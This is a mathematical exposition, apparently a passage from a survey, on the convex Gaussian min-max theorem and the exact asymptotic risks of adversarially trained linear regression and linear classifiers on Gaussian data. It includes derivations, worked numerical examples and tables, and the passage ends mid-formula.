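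$$r^2=\alpha V^2\,\mathbb E\bigl[\mathcal M'(\omega)^2\bigr],\qquad r=\alpha V\,\mathbb E\bigl[Z\,\mathcal M'(\omega)\bigr],\qquad \omega=rZ+\sigma\xi .$$

Here $Z$ and $\xi$ are independent scalar standard Gaussians, and $\mathcal M'$ is the derivative of the envelope. For $\ell(s)=s^2/2$, this derivative is $\omega/(1+V)$. The second equation then gives $V=1/(\alpha-1)$, and the first gives $r^2=\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$.

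For the absolute loss $\ell(s)=|s|$, the proximal operator sets a residual to zero when $|\omega|\le V$, and the second equation reduces to $\Pr(|\omega|\le V)=1/\alpha$. A fraction $1/\alpha=d/n$ of the training points therefore has a residual of exactly zero, as expected, since a least-absolute-deviations fit normally passes through $d$ of its $n$ points. At $\alpha=2$ the first equation gives $r^2\approx1.49\,\sigma^2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for least squares. In the classical limit of many examples per weight, the ratio of $r^2$ for the absolute loss to $r^2$ for least squares is $\pi/2\approx1.57$.

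One step in this derivation is harder than in least squares, because reducing the auxiliary problem to scalars requires exchanging a minimum and a maximum when the objective is not convex-concave. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that the exchange is valid in the limit. A regulariser adds a second Moreau envelope, and the scalar problem then has four variables. In simulations of the absolute loss with an $\ell_1$ penalty at $d=768$, averaged over five datasets, the measured errors agreed closely with the predictions. An adversarial loss can be treated similarly, since it is still convex in $w$ after the inner maximisation, but the dual norm of the weights requires additional scalars.

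### Development of the theorem

Gordon published the general comparison inequality in 1985 as an extension of Slepian's lemma, an earlier result about the maxima of Gaussian processes. In *On Milman's inequality and random subspaces which escape through a mesh*, Gordon (1988) used it to study when a random subspace misses a given set on the sphere. The 1988 version restricts $u$ to the unit sphere and lets $\psi$ depend only on $w$.

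From the mid-2000s, Rudelson and Vershynin, and later Stojnic, used the theorem to study the recovery of sparse vectors from few linear measurements. They proved that certain numbers of measurements are enough for recovery, but not that fewer would fail. In *Meshes that trap random subspaces* (2013), Stojnic then used Gordon's theorem to prove that the theorem itself is, in a sense, optimal. In *A framework to characterize performance of LASSO algorithms* (2013), he applied the same idea to noisy data. Gordon's lemma gave a lower bound on the optimal value of the Lasso, and applying the lemma to a Lagrange dual gave a matching upper bound. Stojnic assumed without proof that the length of the Lasso's error vector stays bounded.

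Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi turned Stojnic's technique into a general theorem with explicit conditions. Later papers usually cite their 2015 conference paper for it; *HEDE* (2024), a method for estimating heritability, takes both probability bounds from that paper as a lemma. Their 2014 preprint located only the norm of the minimiser, under a growth condition on the auxiliary objective. Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi gave the version with an arbitrary excluded set in a paper that appeared in a journal in 2018. That paper also removed the smoothness and strong convexity that earlier exact results had required of the loss. Both extensions matter for adversarial training, where the loss contains a norm that is not differentiable everywhere and the errors depend on more than the length of the weights. In 2020 Javanmard and colleagues used the theorem for adversarially trained regression,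 and Taheri and colleagues used it for classification.

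## Linear regression under Euclidean perturbations

The first adversarial training problem solved with the CGMT was linear regression with the squared loss, $\ell_2$ attacks and independent standard Gaussian features. Here the standard and adversarial errors depend on the trained weights only through two lengths, and Javanmard and colleagues showed how to compute the limits of both errors from an optimisation over five scalars.

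A linear teacher generates the labels:

$$y_i=\frac{\langle w_\star,x_i\rangle}{\sqrt d}+\sigma\xi_i ,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\|w_\star\|_2^2/d$ tends to $\rho$. The theory assumes nothing else about $w_\star$. (Javanmard and colleagues leave out the $\sqrt d$, let the noise variance grow with $d$ and divide the errors by $d$ at the end, which is equivalent.)

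For any weights $w$, let $q=\|w\|_2^2/d$ and $r^2=\|w-w_\star\|_2^2/d$. On a fresh input the residual $y-\langle w,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\Omega^2=\sigma^2+r^2$. The standard risk, which is the expected squared residual, is therefore $\Omega^2$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon_{\rm test}$ adds $\varepsilon_{\rm test}\sqrt q$ to the size of every residual. Since a centred Gaussian has mean absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, the adversarial risk is

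$$\mathrm{AR}=\Omega^2+\varepsilon_{\rm test}^2\,q+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\varepsilon_{\rm test}\sqrt q\;\Omega .$$

### The best trade-off with unlimited data

A learner with unlimited data could determine $w_\star$ exactly, but would still have to choose between low standard risk and low adversarial risk. The true weights $w_\star$ minimise the standard risk. An attacker can change the prediction less when the weights have a smaller norm, so such weights can have a lower adversarial risk even though they predict clean data less well.

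We need only consider multiples of the true weights $w_\star$, because among all vectors of a given length, the one that points along $w_\star$ is the closest to it, and both risks increase with that distance. Javanmard and colleagues reach the same conclusion by minimising weighted sums of the two risks. For the weights $b\,w_\star$, we have $r^2=\rho(1-b)^2$ and $q=\rho b^2$.

Javanmard and colleagues plot the case $\rho=\sigma^2=1$ with a test budget of 0.5. In this case, the true weights have standard risk 1 and adversarial risk $1+0.25+0.798=2.048$. Multiplying them by 0.8 raises the standard risk to 1.04 and lowers the adversarial risk to $1.04+0.16+0.651=1.851$.

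| Multiple $b$ of the true weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving $b$ slightly below 1, away from the true weights, gains more robustness than it loses in accuracy, because the loss of accuracy is quadratic in $1-b$ while the gain in robustness is roughly linear. The adversarial risk is lowest at $b\approx0.517$, and both risks rise as $b$ decreases further. The values of $b$ between 0.517 and 1 therefore form the Pareto curve, the set of linear predictors for which one risk can fall only if the other rises.

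The minimum moves towards $b=0$ as the attack gets stronger, and reaches it when $\varepsilon_{\rm test}=\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sqrt{\rho/(\rho+\sigma^2)}$, or about 0.89 in the example. For stronger attacks, the most robust linear predictor outputs zero for every input. At $d=1000$, an attack of size 0.89 changes a typical input by less than 3 per cent of its length.

### From the training objective to the auxiliary problem

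With finite data, adversarial training minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl(\Bigl|y_i-\frac{\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\sqrt d}\Bigr|+\varepsilon\sqrt q\Bigr)^2 .$$

The CGMT requires an objective in which the data matrix $X$ appears once and linearly, but here it sits inside an absolute value inside a square. Javanmard and colleagues first change variables to $z=(w-w_\star)/\sqrt d$, a vector of length $r$. The residuals become $\sigma\xi-Xz$. They then treat the residuals as a separate variable $s$ and use a multiplier $u$ to enforce $s=\sigma\xi-Xz$:

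$$\min_{z,s}\max_u\ \frac1{\sqrt d}\bigl(u^\top Xz-\sigma u^\top\xi+u^\top s\bigr)+L(s,z),\qquad L(s,z)=\frac1{2d}\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|s_i|+\varepsilon\sqrt q\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\sqrt q=\|w_\star+\sqrt d\,z\|/\sqrt d$ is a convex function of $z$. The sum $|s_i|+\varepsilon\sqrt q$ is convex and non-negative, so its square is convex, and the problem is convex in $(z,s)$ and linear in $u$. The noise is independent of $X$, and the change of variables has absorbed the teacher's contribution to the labels, so the CGMT applies once $z$ and $u$ are restricted to bounded sets. For $z$, a ball with radius slightly larger than the predicted error is enough. The best $u$ is proportional to the vector of slopes of the loss at the training points, and Javanmard and colleagues show that its length is below a constant with probability at least $1-2e^{-cn}$ for some $c>0$.

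The auxiliary problem replaces $u^\top Xz$ by two Gaussian vectors $g$ and $h$:

$$\min_{z,s}\max_u\ \frac1{\sqrt d}\bigl(\|z\|\,g^\top u+\|u\|\,h^\top z-\sigma u^\top\xi+u^\top s\bigr)+L(s,z).$$

### Optimising over directions

The multiplier is the easiest vector to remove. For a fixed length $\beta$, the best $u$ points along $\|z\|g-\sigma\xi+s$, which leaves

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt d}\bigl\|\,\|z\|g-\sigma\xi+s\bigr\|+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt d}h^\top z+L(s,z).$$

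The direction of $z$ is harder to handle because it affects both $h^\top z$ and the length of $w_\star+\sqrt d\,z$, on which $L$ depends. Since $L$ is convex in $z$, we can write $L(s,z)=\max_f\{f^\top z-\tilde L(s,f)\}$, where $\tilde L$ is the convex conjugate of $L$ in $z$. Now $z$ enters only through its length $r$ and the linear term $(\beta h/\sqrt d+f)^\top z$. For fixed $r$, this term is smallest when $z$ points opposite to $\beta h/\sqrt d+f$, and its minimum is $-r\,\|\beta h/\sqrt d+f\|$.

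This step minimises over $z$ before maximising over $\beta$ and $f$, whereas the auxiliary problem has the opposite order. The usual minimax theorem does not justify exchanging them, because $\bigl\|\,\|z\|g-\sigma\xi+s\bigr\|$ need not be convex in $z$. Javanmard and colleagues rely on Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi's argument that the exchange is valid in the limit. The two tail bounds of the previous section suggest why. Moving the maximum outside can only lower the auxiliary value, so Gordon's bound $\Pr(\mathcal C<c)\le2\Pr(\mathcal A\le c)$ still holds with the smaller value on the right. The upper bound on the primary value already had the maximum outside. Both bounds therefore hold for the max-min version of the auxiliary problem.

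The objective is now

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt d}\|rg-\sigma\xi+s\|-r\Bigl\|\frac{\beta h}{\sqrt d}+f\Bigr\|-\tilde L(s,f),$$

which is convex in $(r,s)$ and concave in $(\beta,f)$, so the usual theorem covers every later exchange. Two long vectors remain, $f$ and $s$. The conjugate has an explicit form,

$$\tilde L(s,f)=-\frac{f^\top w_\star}{\sqrt d}+\frac1{2\alpha d^2}\Bigl(\frac d\varepsilon\|f\|-\|s\|_1\Bigr)_+^2-\frac{\|s\|^2}{2d},$$

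where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero.

Replacing each of the two norms in the objective by a squared norm, as in the derivation for general losses, introduces one extra scalar per norm, $\tau_h$ for the norm that contains $f$ and $\tau_g$ for the one that contains $s$. For a given length $\gamma$, the optimal $f$ points along $w_\star-(r\beta/\tau_h)h$, whose length divided by $\sqrt d$ tends to $\sqrt{\rho+r^2\beta^2/\tau_h^2}$. The optimal residuals $s$ are a rescaled soft thresholding of $\sigma\xi-rg$, which moves every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping if it reaches zero. One threshold therefore replaces $n$ unknowns, and the remaining sums converge to Gaussian averages by the law of large numbers.

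### The five scalars

In the proportional limit the problem becomes

$$\max_{\beta,\gamma,\tau_h}\ \min_{r,\tau_g}\ D(r,\beta,\gamma,\tau_h,\tau_g),$$

$$D=\frac{\alpha\beta\,\Omega^2}{2(\tau_g+\beta)}+\frac{\alpha\beta^2\Omega^2}{2\tau_g(\tau_g+\beta)}\Bigl[\operatorname{erf}\Bigl(\frac t{\sqrt2}\Bigr)-At\Bigr]-\frac{r(\gamma^2+\beta^2)}{2\tau_h}+\gamma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{r^2\beta^2}{\tau_h^2}}-\frac{r\tau_h}2+\frac{\beta\tau_g}2 ,$$

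with $\Omega^2=r^2+\sigma^2$ and

$$A=\frac{\gamma(\tau_g+\beta)}{\alpha\varepsilon\beta\,\Omega}=\frac{\beta}{\tau_g}\,t+t\operatorname{erf}\Bigl(\frac t{\sqrt2}\Bigr)+\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,e^{-t^2/2}.$$

The second equality determines $t$, which leaves five unknowns. If $A\le\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the equation has no positive solution and the term with the square brackets drops out. The function $D$ is convex in $(r,\tau_g)$ and concave in $(\beta,\gamma,\tau_h)$, and Javanmard and colleagues prove that the solution is unique. Their theorem covers every $\alpha$ when $\varepsilon>0$, but only $\alpha>1$ when $\varepsilon=0$.

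Each scalar has a concrete meaning at the solution. The values in the table are for $\alpha=4$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\rho=\sigma^2=1$.

| Scalar | Meaning at the solution | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | distance between trained and true weights, divided by $\sqrt d$ | 0.54 |
| $\beta$ | length of the vector of loss slopes at the training points, divided by $\sqrt d$ | 2.50 |
| $\tau_g$ | distance training moves the residuals from the values they would have if each point were left out, divided by $\sqrt d$ | 0.32 |
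| $\gamma$ | strength with which the attack term pulls the weights towards zero | 2.18 |
| $\tau_h$ | strength with which the data pull the weights towards the truth | 2.36 |

The standard risk is $\sigma^2+r^2$, here 1.295. The adversarial risk also needs the length of the trained weights, which follows from the other quantities:

$$\sqrt q=\frac{\beta\,t\,\Omega}{\varepsilon\,\tau_g}.$$

In the example, $t\approx0.037$ and $\sqrt q\approx0.65$, so the adversarial risk at test budget 0.5 is about 1.99. The overlap with the teacher is $m=(\rho+q-r^2)/2\approx0.56$.

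The conditions for a stationary point of $D$ also describe the trained weights as a whole. Their length and their distance from the truth match those of

$$\frac{(\tau_h/r)\,w_\star+\beta\,\zeta}{\tau_h/r+\gamma/\sqrt q},$$

where $\zeta$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. Training thus returns a shrunken copy of the truth plus noise, much as ridge regression does, and $\gamma/\sqrt q$ acts as the ridge penalty. In the example the pull towards the truth is 4.35 per unit of distance and the pull towards zero is 3.36 per unit of length, so the trained weights keep 56 per cent of the signal.

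Unlike the ridge regression loss, the robust loss has a kink where a residual is zero. If a training point's residual would be smaller than $t\Omega$ when the model is fitted without that point, then including the point makes its residual exactly zero. This happens to a fraction $\operatorname{erf}(t/\sqrt2)$ of the points, about 3 per cent here.

### Scarce and plentiful data

To test the theory, Javanmard and colleagues ran gradient descent on the adversarial objective with $d=1000$ for several values of $\alpha$ and many training budgets, keeping the test budget at 0.5. The measured pairs of risks lay close to the predicted curves, which approached the Pareto curve as $\alpha$ grew.

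Solving the scalar problem for two training budgets gives an idea of the sizes involved:

| $\alpha=n/d$ | Standard risk, $\varepsilon=0$ | Adversarial risk, $\varepsilon=0$ | Standard risk, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Adversarial risk, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.73 | 1.30 | 1.99 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 2.18 | 1.24 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 1.02 | 2.08 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

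At four examples per weight, adversarial training lowers both risks. At sixteen, it still lowers the adversarial risk but raises the standard risk from 1.07 to 1.24.

Javanmard and colleagues prove that adversarial training can reach every point of the Pareto curve if $\alpha$ tends to infinity after $n$ and $d$ do. With unlimited data the training objective is the adversarial risk itself, at the training budget instead of the test budget. Its minimiser is a multiple of $w_\star$, and in the example the multiple falls continuously from 1 to 0.517 as the training budget rises from 0 to 0.5. (The proof in the preprint has a wrong denominator in the equation for this multiple, but the theorem still holds.)

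The effect on clean data comes from the usual balance between bias and variance. For $\alpha>1$ and small $\varepsilon$, Javanmard and colleagues obtain

$$\text{standard risk}=\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\alpha-1}-2\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{\sigma^3\alpha^{3/2}}{(\alpha-1)^2\sqrt{\sigma^2+\rho(\alpha-1)}}\;\varepsilon+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is negative at every $\alpha$, so a small enough training budget always lowers the standard risk. With $\rho=\sigma^2=1$, the slope is about $-9.6$ at $\alpha=1.5$, $-0.71$ at $\alpha=4$ and $-0.20$ at $\alpha=10$. At $\alpha=10$, Javanmard and colleagues find that the harm begins at a budget of about 0.15. For larger $\alpha$, the budget that minimizes the standard risk is approximately $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sigma/(\alpha\sqrt\rho)$, or 0.02 at $\alpha=64$. Any fixed budget therefore hurts accuracy once data are plentiful enough, although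 smaller budgets still improve it.

Adversarial training can reduce the standard risk more when there are fewer examples than weights. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the trained weights approach the shortest vector that fits the data exactly, and for $\rho=\sigma^2=1$ its standard risk is $2+\alpha^2/(1-\alpha)$. Predicting zero for every input has risk 2, so even shrinking the weights all the way to zero improves on that fit. Javanmard and colleagues plot the standard risk for several values of $\alpha$ below 1, with simulations averaged over 100 datasets, and it falls as the budget rises from zero to moderate values. They compare this with earlier experiments on neural networks, where adversarial training beat ordinary training on clean data when examples were few.

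On clean data, adversarial training has no advantage over ridge regression here. At $\alpha=4$, a well-tuned ridge penalty gives a standard risk of 1.24, compared with 1.33 for least squares and 1.30 for adversarial training at budget 0.5. If the teacher weights are Gaussian, no estimator has a lower average risk than tuned ridge regression.

### Double descent and interpolation

A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly. In ordinary least squares this becomes possible when $d$ reaches $n$, where the standard risk peaks sharply before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues plotted the standard risk against $d/n$ for several training budgets and found the same pattern. The peak stayed near $d/n=1$ for small $\varepsilon$ and moved to higher $d/n$ as $\varepsilon$ grew. The lowest risk was to the left of the peak, where the model cannot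 interpolate.

Every feature carries signal in this model, so increasing $d$ also adds teacher weights to learn. These curves therefore do not show the effect of adding parameters to a fixed problem. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as a pitfall of such analyses, because each number of features requires different inputs.

They also give a result that helps to explain why the peak moves. Suppose $d>n$ and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, and leave out the factor $1/\sqrt d$ in the score. Infinitely many weight vectors interpolate. The one with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial training objective if and only if

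$$0<\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon=\frac1{n\,\|a\|_\infty},$$

where $a$ is the vector that maximises $a^\top y$ subject to $\|X^\top a\|\le1$ in the attacker's norm.

Interpolation remains optimal under a small attack because shrinking the weights reduces the robust loss by less than the new residuals increase it. At an interpolating solution the objective is $n\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, which is second order in $\varepsilon$, while moving a residual away from zero by $s$ adds about $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|s|$, which is first order. The exact threshold comes from the subgradient of the objective. Each zero residual can contribute any slope between $-1$ and $1$, and balancing the norm term requires slopes of $-n\varepsilon a_i$, which stay within that range exactly when $\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon$.

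Ridge regression and the Lasso interpolate the training data only in the limit as their penalties go to zero. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, contrast this with adversarial training, which switches abruptly to interpolation at a positive perturbation budget.

For the Gaussian model with $\ell_2$ attacks, the threshold is easy to estimate because rotational symmetry makes every direction of $a$ equally likely. With $n=500$ and $\rho=\sigma^2=1$, it is about 0.07 for $d=625$, 0.24 for $d=1000$ and 0.49 for $d=2000$. A training budget of 0.24 rules out interpolation until there are about twice as many weights as examples, which is consistent with the peak moving to the right. The largest entry of a random unit vector in $n$ dimensions is about $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$, so at fixed $\alpha$ the threshold shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.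 In the proportional limit, no positive budget gives exact interpolation, although nearly all points can have zero residual.

Training with a large budget leads to the opposite extreme. Ribeiro and colleagues show that zero weights minimise the objective if and only if $\varepsilon\ge\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where the numerator uses the attacker's norm. In the Gaussian model with $\ell_2$ attacks this ratio tends to

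$$\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+\sigma^2}+\frac1\alpha}.$$

For $\rho=\sigma^2=1$, the limit is about 1.98 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.09 at $\alpha=4$. With unlimited data it is 0.89, which is the budget above which the best robust predictor does not depend on its input.

Ribeiro and colleagues also use $\bar\varepsilon$ to bound how much an attack can hurt the interpolating solution. The difference between the square roots of the adversarial and standard risks is at most $\varepsilon_{\rm test}/\bar\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square adversarial error on the training set at budget $\bar\varepsilon$. That training error is $\bar\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$ because all the clean residuals are zero, so the threshold cancels and the bound is $\varepsilon_{\rm test}\|\hat w\|_*$. A higher threshold therefore guarantees robustness only if the weights are also small in the dual norm.

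### Other norms and correlated features

Javanmard and colleagues analyze $\ell_2$ attacks on uncorrelated features. They note that the analysis extends to Gaussian features with any covariance matrix, though the derivation is longer. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, cover every covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and every attack norm, but they study the best achievable risks, not the outcome of training on $n$ examples, and their estimates are correct only up to constant factors.

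With the score $\langle w,x\rangle$, the standard risk is $E(w)=\sigma^2+(w-w_\star)^\top\Sigma(w-w_\star)$, and the adversarial risk has the same form as before:

$$E(w)+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_*\sqrt{E(w)} .$$

The last term makes the minimiser hard to find, so Dohmatob and Scetbon drop it. The remaining expression is never larger than the true adversarial risk. Because $2ab\le a^2+b^2$, the true risk is at most $1+\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx1.8$ times as large. Hence the weights

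$$\arg\min_w\ \bigl\{(w-w_\star)^\top\Sigma(w-w_\star)+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2\bigr\}$$

have an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.8 of the best possible. For an $\ell_2$ attack they are $(\Sigma+\varepsilon^2I)^{-1}\Sigma w_\star$, a ridge-type shrinkage of the truth with penalty $\varepsilon^2$. With uncorrelated features and $\varepsilon=0.5$ this is $w_\star/1.25$, the multiple 0.8 from the earlier example. Its adversarial risk of 1.85 is only about 5 per cent above the minimum of 1.76, so the guarantee can be quite pessimistic.

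A penalty smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ gives weights closer to the true weights. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that, for any required level of accuracy, some penalty between 0 and $\varepsilon^2$ gives the lowest adversarial risk at that level, again up to a constant factor. If the penalty $\varepsilon^2$ already gives the required accuracy, accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

The trade-off can be much more severe when features are correlated. Suppose the $k$-th eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ falls as $k^{-\eta}$ with $\eta>1$, and the squared coefficient of $w_\star$ along the $k$-th eigenvector falls as $k^{-\zeta}$. For $\zeta>1$, the true weights have bounded length and are close to optimally robust against $\ell_2$ attacks. For $\zeta\le1$, their length grows without limit as $d$ increases. Most of this length lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, so it contributes little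 to predictions on clean data but lets an attacker change predictions substantially.

For instance, let $\eta=2$, $\zeta=0.5$ and $d=10{,}000$, with no label noise. The true weights have zero standard risk, but an attack with budget 0.1, about 8 per cent of the length of a typical input, raises their risk to about 1.99. Predicting zero for every clean input gives a lower risk, 1.34. The shrunken weights with penalty $\varepsilon^2=0.01$ have a standard risk of about 0.02 and an adversarial risk of about 0.10.

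The true weights can be fragile even when the features are uncorrelated, if the attack uses a non-Euclidean norm. Dohmatob and Scetbon take unit-variance features, an $\ell_\infty$ attack and true weights $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1d$. These weights sum to about $\log d$, so an attacker who can change each feature by only $1/\log d$ can shift the prediction by about 1. If the label noise is negligible, the best achievable adversarial risk still tends to zero as $d$ grows, because a predictor can drop the many small weights and lose little accuracy.

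More data does not solve this problem for ordinary least squares. In *Robust Linear Regression*, the preprint of the same work, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) fitted least squares to simulated data with power-law eigenvalues at $d=10{,}000$. As the number of examples increased, the adversarial risk converged to that of the true weights. This limit was close to the best achievable risk for $\zeta>1$ but far above it for $\zeta\le1$.

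Penalising $\|w\|_*$ avoids the fragility but requires choosing the strength of the penalty. For the Lasso, the theoretically recommended strength depends on the noise variance, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training can achieve comparable bounds on the prediction error with a budget that does not depend on the noise variance. Because the cross term in the robust loss grows with the residuals, noisier labels produce a stronger penalty.

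## Classifying two Gaussian clusters under norm-bounded attacks

Adversarial training of a linear classifier has a sharp threshold in $\alpha=n/d$, the number of training examples per weight. Below it, some hyperplane classifies every training example correctly under any allowed attack, and the weights grow without limit. Above it, no such hyperplane exists, and the training loss has a finite minimiser. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi located the threshold for data in two Gaussian clusters and computed the limiting accuracies on both sides.

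### The cluster model

An input with label $y$ is $x=y\mu+z$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, so the clusters have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The length $\|\mu\|_2$ tends to a constant $s$, and the score is $\langle w,x\rangle$ without the factor $1/\sqrt d$. The budget $\varepsilon$ is of the same order as $\|\mu\|_p$, because an attacker who can shift inputs by $\mu$ can move both centres to the origin.

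On a fresh input the margin under attack is $y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. It is Gaussian with mean $\langle\mu,w\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ and variance $\|w\|_2^2$, so the accuracies are

$$A_{\rm std}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle\mu,w\rangle}{\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad A_{\rm rob}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle\mu,w\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

Let $\kappa$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. The accuracy is $\Phi(s\kappa)$ on clean inputs and $\Phi(s\kappa-\varepsilon)$ under $\ell_2$ attacks. Both increase with $\kappa$, so weights along $\mu$ maximize them.

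Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the weights of a given length that maximize $\langle\mu,w\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ are proportional to $\mu$ soft-thresholded by $\varepsilon$. These weights are zero on features that separate the clusters only slightly, so gaining robustness lowers standard accuracy somewhat.

No classifier, linear or not, has a lower robust error than these weights. As a benchmark for adversarial training, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification* (2023), use a formula of Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal for the lowest attainable robust error. For uncorrelated features and a budget too small to move the centres together, it is

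$$1-\Phi\Bigl(\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|\mu-\delta\|_2\Bigr).$$

The attacker moves the two centres as close together as the budget allows, and the classifier must separate the shifted clusters. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the shifted centre $\mu-\delta$ is the soft-thresholded $\mu$.

The table gives the errors for $s=1$, centres with Gaussian entries, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\tilde\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ per feature. The last two columns describe the soft-thresholded weights.

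| $\tilde\varepsilon$ | Robust error, weights along $\mu$ | Lowest robust error | Standard error at the lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.170 |
| 0.9 | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.198 |

### Robust separability

Measured in the attacker's norm, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|\langle w,x\rangle|/\|w\|_{p^*}$. The training data are robustly separable if some hyperplane through the origin has every training input on the correct side at a distance greater than $\varepsilon$. In terms of the weights, this means that some $w$ satisfies

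$$y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}>0\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

Scaling up such a $w$ multiplies every margin by the same factor. As the factor grows, the logistic loss tends to zero but never reaches it, so no finite minimiser exists. If the data are not robustly separable, every direction leaves at least one training point with a margin of zero or less. Typically some margin is strictly negative, so scaling up the weights eventually raises the loss, and the minimiser is bounded.

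A classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, and this direction can converge even when the length diverges. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use earlier theorems on gradient descent to show that, with small enough steps, the direction tends to that of the solution of

$$\min_w\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

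This is a maximum-margin classifier. Late in training, the loss at each point falls roughly exponentially with its margin, so the points with the smallest margins dominate the gradient, and gradient descent keeps increasing those margins. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi list the hinge loss among the losses covered, but its gradient is exactly zero once every margin reaches 1, so gradient descent can stop before it finds the maximum-margin direction.

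For $\ell_2$ attacks, the maximum-margin direction does not depend on $\varepsilon$. If $w=\ell u$ with $u$ of length 1, the constraints become $\ell\,(\min_i y_i\langle u,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon)\ge1$, so the smallest $\ell$ requires the $u$ with the largest minimum margin for any $\varepsilon$. Therefore, $\ell_2$ adversarial training ends at the same classifier as ordinary training on every separable dataset, not only on Gaussian clusters in the high-dimensional limit.

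### The threshold theorem

Rescaling gives an equivalent condition for robust separability: some $w$ with $\|w\|_{p^*}\le1/\varepsilon$ has $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle>1$ for every $i$. To find when such a $w$ exists, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi attach a multiplier $u_i\ge0$ to each training point and study

$$\min_{\|w\|_{p^*}\le1/\varepsilon}\ \max_{u\ge0}\ \sum_{i=1}^n u_i\bigl(1-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\bigr).$$

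The value is zero if some $w$ gives every point a margin of at least 1, and infinite otherwise. Since $y_ix_i$ equals $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise that is independent of the label, the Gaussian matrix appears once and linearly, so the CGMT applies directly.

Let $a$ be the component of $w$ along $\mu$ and $b$ the length of the remaining part. In the auxiliary problem, the best multipliers put weight only on the points that fall short of margin 1. A suitable $w$ exists if

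$$\sqrt n\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(1-sa+\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,G)_+^2\bigr]}\ \le\ \langle h,w\rangle$$

for some allowed $w$, where $G$ is a standard Gaussian, $h$ is a vector of $d$ standard Gaussians and $(t)_+=\max(0,t)$. The left side measures how far the points would fall short if the weights could not adapt to the noise in the training inputs. The right side measures how much such adaptation can help.

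For given $a$ and $b$, the right side can be as large as about $\sqrt d\,\omega(a,b)$, where $\omega$ is the limit of a spherical width. The spherical width of a set $S$ is the average of $\sup_{z\in S}\langle z,v\rangle$ over random unit vectors $v$, or how far the set extends in a typical direction. The relevant set contains the vectors $z$ perpendicular to $\mu$ with

$$\|z\|_2\le b,\qquad \Bigl\|z+a\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|_2}\Bigr\|_{p^*}\le\frac1\varepsilon .$$

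Without the second constraint the set is a ball of radius $b$ and its width tends to $b$. A larger budget tightens the second constraint and can only reduce the width. Squaring both sides of the inequality and dividing by $d$ gives the threshold:

$$\alpha_*=\max_{a,\;b\ge0}\ \frac{\omega(a,b)^2}{\mathbb E\bigl[(1-sa+\sqrt{a^2+b^2}\,G)_+^2\bigr]} .$$

If $\alpha<\alpha_*$, the probability that the data are robustly separable tends to 1, and if $\alpha>\alpha_*$, it tends to 0. (The paper prints a minimum in this formula and suggests that the threshold should fall as $\|\mu\|_2$ grows. Its proof and examples require the maximum, and the threshold then rises.)

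The theorem assumes that $\|\mu\|_2$ and the spherical width converge. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that the width does converge if the entries of $\sqrt d\,\mu$ settle into a fixed distribution with finite second and $p$-th moments. For $\ell_2$ attacks only the length of $\mu$ matters, and the maximisation reduces to one variable. In terms of the cosine $\kappa$, their formula becomes

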